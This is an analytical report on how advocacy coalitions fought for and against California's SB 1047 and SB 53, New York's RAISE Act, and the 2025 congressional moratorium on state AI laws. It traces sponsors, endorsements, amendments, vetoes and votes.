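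Prominent academics also backed the bill. In August, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders in support, and a longer list of academics signed the open letter to Newsom in early September. Employees of AI companies then published their own statement, though some of their employers opposed the bill. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signers included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, and the head of legal at xAI. A few companies also supported the bill. The start-up Imbue, which thought it might one day build a covered model, wrote in a letter quoted on *Support for SB 1047* that the bill struck "an appropriate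 balance".

The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published letters from unions and women's groups explaining their support. SAG-AFTRA, which had about 160,000 members, mentioned the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also said it knew the dangers of AI "all too well", because people had used the technology to make fake pornography of its members and copy their likenesses. SB 1047 did not directly address either problem, but the union called it "a measured first step" toward protecting its members and the public.

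The National Organization for Women, with about 500,000 members, wrote that women and other vulnerable groups would suffer disproportionately from the catastrophes experts feared. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she also saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women in California, compared AI with social media and said it did not want to be "stuck playing catch up again". ParentsTogether Action (2024) made the same comparison in its letter to Newsom.

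NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, published a joint letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, a bill closer to performers' work, on disclosing the data that developers use to train generative AI. More than a hundred people in film and television, including J.J. Abrams, Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill, also signed an open letter. They wrote that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

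The sponsors recruited many of these supporters. On *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, they invited organizations to sign a shared letter and asked individuals to write their own, without a template, so that Newsom would receive different arguments. They offered creators talking points, draft scripts and comments on their videos.

The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, tallied its supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), published on the day of the veto. They counted over 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, over 100 youth leaders and over 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, as well as unions including the Service Employees International Union and the California Federation of Labor Unions. They also reported over 4,000 calls to the governor's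 office in September and over 7,000 signatures on a petition.

The sponsors defined their coalition loosely, counting "the California legislature" and "77% of California voters" as members. A poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against. That is still a large majority, but answering a pollster is a much weaker commitment than lobbying for a bill. The 4,000 calls were also a modest number for a state of almost 40 million people.

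Most of the unions, artists and parents' groups wrote in support in September, when the legislature had already passed the final text and Newsom could only sign or reject it. The sponsors therefore gained their endorsements without having to negotiate over the text. Economic Security California Action, by contrast, had joined early enough to get its own provisions into the bill.

### Safety advocates who wanted a stronger bill

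The Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047 but wanted a stronger bill. It asked legislators to remove the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and crimes committed by AI, which it thought too high and almost impossible to measure in early tests. It also wanted regulators or certified outsiders to audit developers' compliance. The final bill kept the damage threshold but partly met the request for audits. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the state's Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for private auditors.

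*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The professors pointed out that developers would assess their own risks and would not need a license or government permission to train a model. The bill also did not impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. The professors used these omissions to persuade moderates that the bill was mild, but the omissions also show how much further a law could have gone.

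PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are not on the committee's April list of supporters or the sponsors' September list. SB 1047 would have let companies continue work that these groups want to stop. But the September list was incomplete, so the groups may not have refused to join. The clearest demands for a stronger bill came from people who still supported this one.

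### Anthropic's conditions and the August amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state penalizes a company for poor precautions before any harm occurs. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the company preferred to make developers pay for catastrophes they caused.

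Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best way to make advanced AI safe, so a detailed rule might lock in bad methods, while a company that expected to pay for a disaster would have a reason to look for better ones. That incentive works best for harms that a company could survive and pay for. A company facing claims from a pandemic might go bankrupt before it compensated the victims, and no lawsuit could compensate anyone for human extinction. People who feared the worst outcomes therefore had good reason to want enforcement before the harm occurred.

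Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic asked for. The August amendments removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to KQED. They also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have issued safety guidance and reviewed developers' reports. Wiener said he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, since California had a large budget deficit. He insisted that he would not accept amendments "that would make it weak".

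On 21 August Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this, according to ThePrint. The main benefits he saw were more openness about safety and pressure on companies to invest in reducing risk, Fortune (2024) reported. In the same letter, Anthropic (2024) complained that the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred, that the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short, and that the whistleblower protections were too broad.

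The coalition could cite Amodei's letter against the claim that no serious developer could accept the bill. But the endorsement was lukewarm, and Anthropic sounded more critical the following year, when it endorsed SB 53 and wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort.

### The opposition

Nine business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill in April. They argued that size was a poor measure of danger, since small models could do more harm than large ones, and that the computing threshold would be out of date within a year. They also claimed that developers could not comply, because they would have to prove a model safe before training it but could not test it until they had trained it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee rejected that reading, because a developer that could not rule out danger in advance could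 still begin training once it had put safeguards in place. It agreed, however, that some of the bill's definitions were too vague.

Many opponents worried about the bill's effect on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and alter. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and its allies argued in their *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that no developer could guarantee what strangers would do with such a model. They said liability would therefore gradually end the release of powerful open models, which safety researchers themselves used. The academics who supported the bill replied that a developer can never recall a released model, and that companies should hesitate before releasing a dangerous one.

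Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's global lead in technology. Among the large AI companies, OpenAI wanted federal rules instead, Meta said the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development, and Microsoft took no position.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and AI investor, argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He told KQED that he welcomed efforts to make the bill "less bad" but did not think it would make AI safer. The academics answered in their open letter that a terrorist who uses a model to cause mass harm will ignore any rule about how to use it, so whoever built the model must bear some of the responsibility.

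Members of Congress from the senator's own party also opposed the bill, including Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna and former Speaker of the House Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". In a letter of 19 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

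The bill attracted national attention because other states or companies might treat a California law as a national standard. Hendrycks hoped they would, and told The Verge that the rest of the country follows when California leads on important regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) argued that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his bill, but expected Congress to find it hard to pass one.

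In a joint letter published by the CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, some opponents asked for a veto but said they could support "something similar" the following year. They suggested an executive order or a bill based on new federal safety standards.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The Assembly approved the amended version 49 to 15 in late August, with votes from both parties, and the Senate then agreed to the changes 29 to 9. Senate opposition grew over the summer even though Wiener had weakened the bill.

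Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. According to Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*, he complained that a large system would face strict standards for "even the most basic functions". His other concerns included the burden on AI companies and California's lead in the industry.

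Newsom did not reject regulation altogether. Crouse (2024) reported in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* that his office said the bill fell short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution". The same day, he announced a group of advisers on AI rules that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047.

Wiener answered that the governor had faulted the bill for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed this advice while legislators could still change the text. The sponsors' responses again reflected their different reasons for wanting the bill. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety", while Olle said it showed the power of "the deep pocketed tech industry".

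### Weighing the reasons for the defeat

Business associations had told legislators in April that small models could be more dangerous than large ones, and Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings resembles Ng's argument for regulating uses. Even so, some supporters doubted that anyone sincerely thought SB 1047 too narrow. Business groups were unlikely to accept a wider bill, because they had also called its definition of a covered model too broad. Covering small models to meet Newsom's objection would have deprived Wiener of his best defense against the charge that he was burdening start-ups.

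Newsom's later conduct also suggests that SB 1047's duties and liability troubled him more than its focus on large models, which was the objection he emphasized. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also targets large developers but relies mainly on disclosure. If so, the bill's content did contribute to its defeat.

Industry opposition better explains why the governor vetoed the bill after it had passed so easily. Legislators heard many of the same objections and still approved it by more than three to one in each house. Companies and investors then had to persuade only one person. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign, and Newsom's concern for California's lead in AI matched what opponents had been telling him. This doesn't prove that lobbying changed his mind, since he may have agreed with them from the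 start. Opposition from Pelosi and other congressional Democrats also made it easier for him to veto a bill that most Democrats in Sacramento had supported.

The coalition had many famous supporters, but SB 1047 was a secondary concern for several of its largest groups. That September, Newsom signed two bills against unauthorized digital copies of performers, which addressed the actors' main grievance more directly than SB 1047 did. He could then veto SB 1047 and still claim to have protected SAG-AFTRA's members. The sponsors also didn't find out what the governor would accept before the legislature finished its work. Wiener blamed Newsom's office for that, but the August amendments had addressed Anthropic's concerns more fully than the governor's.

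Legislators had little prospect of overriding Newsom's veto. California requires a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had originally received enough votes in the Senate but was five short of the override threshold in the Assembly, so the sponsors would have needed to win over more members there.

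## How did coalitions get SB 53 and the RAISE Act signed?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most powerful AI models. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their advice. It required much less of AI companies than SB 1047, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. By then, New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to replace most of its text with California's.

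### The governor's experts

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published their final report in June 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, summarizes their reasoning. Tobacco companies knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. AI companies likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models, so the experts wanted them to disclose what they know. They also recommended incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation.

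SB 53 already existed when the report came out, but it covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Wiener announced on 9 July that he would add the experts' recommendations, which Encode (2025) welcomed as a "trust-but-verify" approach. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for the final bill because it came before SB 53 required any company to publish a safety plan.

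The report made the bill easier for Newsom to sign because the bill's main ideas came from his own advisers. Encode said that the governor's office also helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. A year earlier, Wiener had complained that the office gave him no such advice on SB 1047 while he could still change it.

SB 53 departed from some of the experts' advice. They had stressed independent evaluation, but the final bill requires no audits. They had also warned against using company size to decide which companies to regulate, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. SB 53 still places most of its duties on companies with high revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the warning about size in a letter opposing the bill.

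### From SB 1047's duties to SB 53's

The committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The table compares the main provisions.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
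| Before training | Write a safety protocol, secure the model and be able to shut it down | No separate duty |
| Before release | Test for critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a report on the model, including a summary of risk assessments |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | A statement of how far outside evaluators took part |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees | Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks |
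| Penalties | Up to 10% of the computing cost of training, or 30% for repeat offenses | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Changes to the law's scope | A new state board could make them | The Department of Technology can only recommend them to legislators |
| Cloud providers | Check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty |
| CalCompute | Included | Included |

SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety measures. A large developer must publish a framework that describes which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It must then follow the framework, and it may not make materially false statements about doing so. The dangers covered are single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.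 To count, an incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those in SB 1047. For a model whose computing cost $200 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first offense and $60 million for a repeat. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of a company large enough to need a framework. SB 1047's penalties would have applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent danger, while SB 53's apply when a company fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own plan.

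### What the sponsors conceded

SB 53 was weaker still by the time it passed. To reduce opposition, legislators made these changes over the summer:

- They dropped independent audits. An August letter from Encode (2025) still described audits that would begin in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the computing threshold.
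- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They let companies keep risk assessments of internally used models from the public, and required only confidential summaries for the state.
- They limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.
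- They barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

Losing the audits did the most damage to "trust but verify", because without them the state depends largely on what companies publish and what their employees report. The change to whistleblower protection made this worse, because outside testers are often contractors. The new definition of an incident also means that a company would not have to report the theft of its most powerful model as a critical safety incident unless the theft led to death or injury.

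The sponsors did keep a reporting requirement for models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. This matters because a company may use its most capable model for research long before selling it. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that industry wanted this requirement removed and that it survived because advocates negotiated hard. She has an interest in claiming the credit, but the requirement was in dispute, since the business associations called quarterly reports unnecessary in their letter.

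SB 53 also kept CalCompute, but the state has to build it only if legislators fund it. In its August letter, Encode argued that the cluster would therefore add no cost for now. The law also allows the University of California to accept private donations for CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute had objected to such donations in 2024 but still supported SB 53.

### A change of sponsors

The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, alongside Encode and Economic Security California Action. Neither the Action Fund nor SB 53's sponsors seem to have given a public reason. The most likely explanation is that the people who ran the Action Fund's SB 1047 campaign had left. Nathan Calvin led its work with Wiener on that bill before joining Encode, according to Encode's page *Nathan Calvin*. Thomas Woodside, then an Action Fund policy analyst, also worked on the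 bill, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He then co-founded the Secure AI Project and became a lead advocate for SB 53, according to The Intelligence Horizon's *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy*. The project's co-founder Nick Beckstead also came from the Center.

The Action Fund may also have thought the new bill too weak. It was not among the registered supporters in September, and the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel", but did not otherwise criticize it. The three sponsors were already in place when SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, so the Action Fund cannot have given up sponsorship over the summer's concessions.

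### Companies and other allies

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 by the hearing on 11 September. Its letter described the summaries of internal risks as confidential, which was one of the late changes, so it was endorsing the narrowed bill. Anthropic wrote that it would prefer federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, its main argument was that without a law, AI companies might drop their safety commitments to compete with one another.

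OpenAI was less open about its position. Revanur said the company had dropped its formal opposition but that Encode knew it was still lobbying against the bill in Sacramento. OpenAI also told Newsom that it preferred federal standards, according to All Global News' *Scott Wiener on AI Dangers & Big Tech Transparency*. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, quoted in Project Liberty's newsletter, warned that the law "risks squeezing out startups". However, few startups train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those that do are exempt from most of the duties until their revenue passes $500 million.

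The concessions reduced the business lobby's opposition but did not end it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, opposed SB 53 "unless amended", as did TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They thanked Wiener for his changes but still thought a $1 million penalty was too high for "a possible paperwork error", and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained fully opposed.

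The committee listed about 50 supporters of SB 53 besides its sponsors, compared with 38 at SB 1047's hearing in April 2024. They included Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and ParentsTogether Action, whereas no parents' group had registered support for SB 1047 at that earlier stage. The state's labor federation and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union also supported SB 53. But the list lacked some of the coalition's best-known earlier members, including SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which had both written to Newsom about SB 1047. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were also absent.

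The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September. After Newsom signed it, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) mentioned access to computing power before safety when describing the new law. The Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025) called it "a landmark moment" and said more work remained.

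### New York's stronger bill

Assemblymember Alex Bores wanted to revive some of SB 1047's ideas in New York, according to a January 2025 MIT Technology Review article preserved by Longterm Wiki. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act. Outside groups had no formal role like that of bill sponsors in California. Encode, ParentsTogether Action, and the Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the power of large technology companies, campaigned for the bill. Accountable Tech, another critic of the industry, supported it together with youth activists.

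Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, the Senate by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *New York RAISE Act*. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered smaller models trained to imitate these, a process called distillation, if that training cost more than $5 million. Developers had to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

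The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the RAISE Act, like SB 53, left out SB 1047's liability for the harm that models cause. But it kept a version of SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. A developer could not deploy a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (quoted in WSHU, 2025).

Suppose a company's tests show that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. New York's bill would have barred the company from releasing the model until it had reduced that danger to a reasonable level, even if the company's own safety framework allowed the release. California's law would require the company to publish a summary of its findings and follow the safety framework it wrote. If the company had promised in that framework not to release such a model, releasing it would break the law. But the company could weaken the promise as long as it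 published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Lobbyists told Hochul that the ban was vague and could stifle innovation. The word "unreasonable" is open to argument, and a careful company might learn only in court that its safeguards had fallen short. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter from trade associations and free-market groups, also criticized the annual independent audits in an early version of the bill. Its signers thought new firms could not afford the audits and that New York would in effect regulate developers nationwide. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, argued, as opponents of SB 1047 had, that such a law would block the release of powerful open-source models.

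### The rewrite and the parents' letter

With little more than a week left to decide on the RAISE Act, Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with SB 53, almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported the plan on 11 December. Best Law Firms' *Federal Push for Uniform AI Rules Collides with New York’s Rewrite* says the proposal would have removed the deployment ban, replaced the $100 million training-cost threshold with $500 million in annual revenue, and required companies to disclose incidents only after harm occurred. An anonymous source told Transformer that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) described the proposal as "a hard no for lawmakers".

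More than 150 New York parents, some of whom had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, wrote to Governor Hochul on 12 December, asking her to sign the RAISE Act "as passed by the New York State Legislature" (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project organized the letter. The parents compared AI companies with social media companies, which they said had known about harm to young people and chosen to do nothing. They also noted that the bill would keep a company from releasing a dangerous system until it had fixed the problem.

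The parents tied the bill closely to their own losses. Their examples of a "catastrophic failure" included a model that encourages children to harm themselves, alongside one that helps make biological weapons. The RAISE Act's definitions resembled SB 53's and were aimed at much larger disasters, so a chatbot's influence on one child probably would not have counted. Safety groups had an interest in the parents' broader reading, because grieving parents could persuade a governor when warnings about future models might not. As a result, some signers may have expected more from the law than it could deliver.

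The letter described the bill as "minimalist" and, like SB 53, based on transparency, but it also defended the deployment ban, which went well beyond transparency. The first argument could weaken the second, since a governor who accepted that the two bills were alike could conclude that New York would lose little by adopting California's version.

### The deal of December 2025

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. The legislators had given up the most important part of their bill, the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also accepted much lower penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the revenue threshold of $500 million. The threshold exempts some companies that the June bill would have covered, such as a firm with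 $100 million in revenue that spent $150 million training a model.

They won back some terms that California's law lacks. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that opponents had pushed hard for California's 15-day deadline, but they managed only to limit which incidents companies must report. The parents had not sought the new office, and their letter had praised the original bill because it "does not create a new bureaucracy".

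New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it the following year. Hochul signed the June text on that basis, and the enacted law still lacked the agreed revisions on 5 January 2026, according to Schwartz (2026), in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that legislators introduced the amending bill the next day. The amendments were final by April, and the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

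The deal does not seem to have publicly split the bill's supporters. Bores said the negotiators had "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like". In a release on 20 December, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) praised legislators for standing firm, eight days after it had helped parents ask for the unamended bill. Encode also counts the law among its successes. Individual parents may have been disappointed, but the organizations that spoke for the campaign claimed a victory. The headline of City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) was more mixed.

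The supporters had reason to accept the deal, because Hochul could have vetoed the bill if they rejected it. In June, the bill had passed each house with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but legislators who vote for a bill do not always vote to override a veto by a governor of their own party. Industry groups were also pleased. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, called the alignment with California "a positive step".

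### A smaller demand or a broader coalition?

The coalitions had enough support in both legislatures to pass SB 1047 in California, which restricted releasing models, and the RAISE Act in New York, which had a similar ban. Governors Newsom and Hochul objected, but both later signed laws without the ban. The best explanation for their signatures is therefore that these laws demanded less.

Broader coalitions explain less of why the bills were signed. SB 53 had more registered supporters than SB 1047 had at its April 2024 hearing, but it lacked the actors and women's groups that had joined the earlier campaign. Anthropic's firmer support was valuable, but it was partly a result of asking for less, since SB 53 left out the mandates the company had disliked in SB 1047. In New York, the parents were sympathetic advocates, but the campaign still lost the bill's most far-reaching provision.

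The coalitions did affect which provisions survived in each law. Advocates helped preserve California's reports on internally used models, and New York's legislators could point to outside support when they refused Hochul's first offer. Revanur also argues that the two California campaigns cannot be separated, because SB 1047 introduced legislators to the issue and led Newsom to appoint the experts whose report became the core of SB 53. Newsom announced the group on the day he vetoed SB 1047, which supports her argument. She concedes, however, that new AI models had made Sacramento more anxious by the time SB 53 was considered, so the bill might have been easier to pass even with a weaker campaign behind it.

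Accepting a weaker bill in one state can also lower expectations elsewhere. Hochul could use SB 53 as a ready-made replacement for a stronger bill, and companies could argue that states should have uniform rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) tried to prevent the same thing in Congress. It quoted Newsom's own experts, who found that "transparency alone is insufficient". Revanur is more hopeful. She thinks each law makes the next one easier because governors and legislators feel safer once another state has acted.

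Events in Illinois give her some support. In May 2026, its legislature passed SB 315, which requires the independent audits that California had dropped in 2025, less than a year earlier. OpenAI backed the bill, although it had opposed audits during the fight over SB 53. Revanur suggested that employees had pressured OpenAI's lobbyists, that outside critics had begun to have an effect, and that the company had seen its earlier hostility to regulation fail. These are an outsider's guesses, but the change itself is important.

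It is less clear whether the alliances carried over from state to state as the demand did. Revanur said the California law had made Encode's work easier in Illinois, but she did not describe what the unions or parents' groups did there. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed California's SB 813 in 2026, but their support does not show what the other members of the earlier campaigns thought of the bill.

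## How was the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws defeated?

While legislators in California and New York were working on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Under the House version, neither state could have enforced its new law until the mid-2030s. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July, although it had seemed likely to pass the weekend before.

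### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

The moratorium offered no federal AI rules, although Congress usually puts a national rule in place of the state laws it overrides, as it did for trucking in 1994. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had opposed SB 1047. Thierer modeled it on a 1998 law against state and local taxes on internet transactions, according to R Street's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

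In early 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz called for federal law to preempt state AI laws. Google also asked for a national framework for frontier models, while OpenAI asked for a purely voluntary one. A technology lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that the provision really came from Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbyist said the larger companies wanted it too, but feared that asking for so much would look greedy.

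According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its text on a Sunday night in May and approved it that Wednesday by 29 votes to 24. The text would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems. It exempted "generally applicable" laws, those that treat AI like anything else, such as bans on deceptive business practices. Before the full House voted, the drafters also exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported. The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

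Some members had not noticed the moratorium in the 940-page bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on 3 June that she would have voted no if she had known about it, and that she would vote against the bill if the Senate returned it with the moratorium still included. The bill had passed the House by one vote, so party leaders could not ignore her.

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, judges whether each provision complies.

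A ban on enforcing state laws has no obvious effect on federal spending, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied it to federal grants. His committee's text, released on 5 June, offered states $500 million in new grants if they observed the moratorium, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The grants would come through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which extends internet service to places that lack it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, called the new money "a fig leaf" in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* and expected the parliamentarian to reject the provision.

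She accepted it on 21 June. The ruling surprised Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist and a Senate aide for two decades before that, who told Obsolete he had "never seen that before".

Cruz's solution created a new problem because the text could be read as putting at risk all of the $42.5 billion that BEAD already had to distribute. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a private memo of 26 June 2025, Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote that the effect on existing grants broke the Byrd Rule, though they thought the parliamentarian might have noticed this already. She reopened her decision the same day. Under the revised text, a state risked its share of the $42.5 billion only if it accepted some of the new $500 million.

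That revision made the moratorium much weaker against the states that safety groups cared about most. According to Obsolete's calculations, Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from BEAD, but Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent. New York could turn down the new money and keep the RAISE Act. A poor, rural state would find the money harder to refuse, and if it accepted, it would have to give up its AI laws or risk losing a much larger grant.

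### Who asked Congress to drop it

Opponents sent Congress at least seven collective appeals.

| Date in 2025 | Signers | Organizers |
|---|---|---|
| May | 40 state attorneys general | The attorneys general |
| 19 May | More than 140 organizations | Demand Progress |
| 21 May | 77 organizations | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and Young People's Alliance |
| 3 June | 260 state legislators | Americans for Responsible Innovation helped |
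| 25 June | More than 140 organizations | Demand Progress |
| 27 June | 17 Republican governors | Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas |
| 30 June | More than 130 organizations | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Common Sense Media and Young People's Alliance |

These numbers cannot be added together because many groups signed more than one letter. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Common Sense Media and Demand Progress all signed both the 25 June and 30 June letters.

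Demand Progress recruited signers mainly from the left. Its first letter went to House leaders, and Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) lists the Alphabet Workers Union, the American Federation of Musicians and Public Citizen, a consumer group, among the signers. The second letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), went to the Senate with signatures from civil rights groups, nurses' unions and environmental campaigns. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, signed alongside Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signers wrote of the rest of the budget bill that "there are some provisions on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other".

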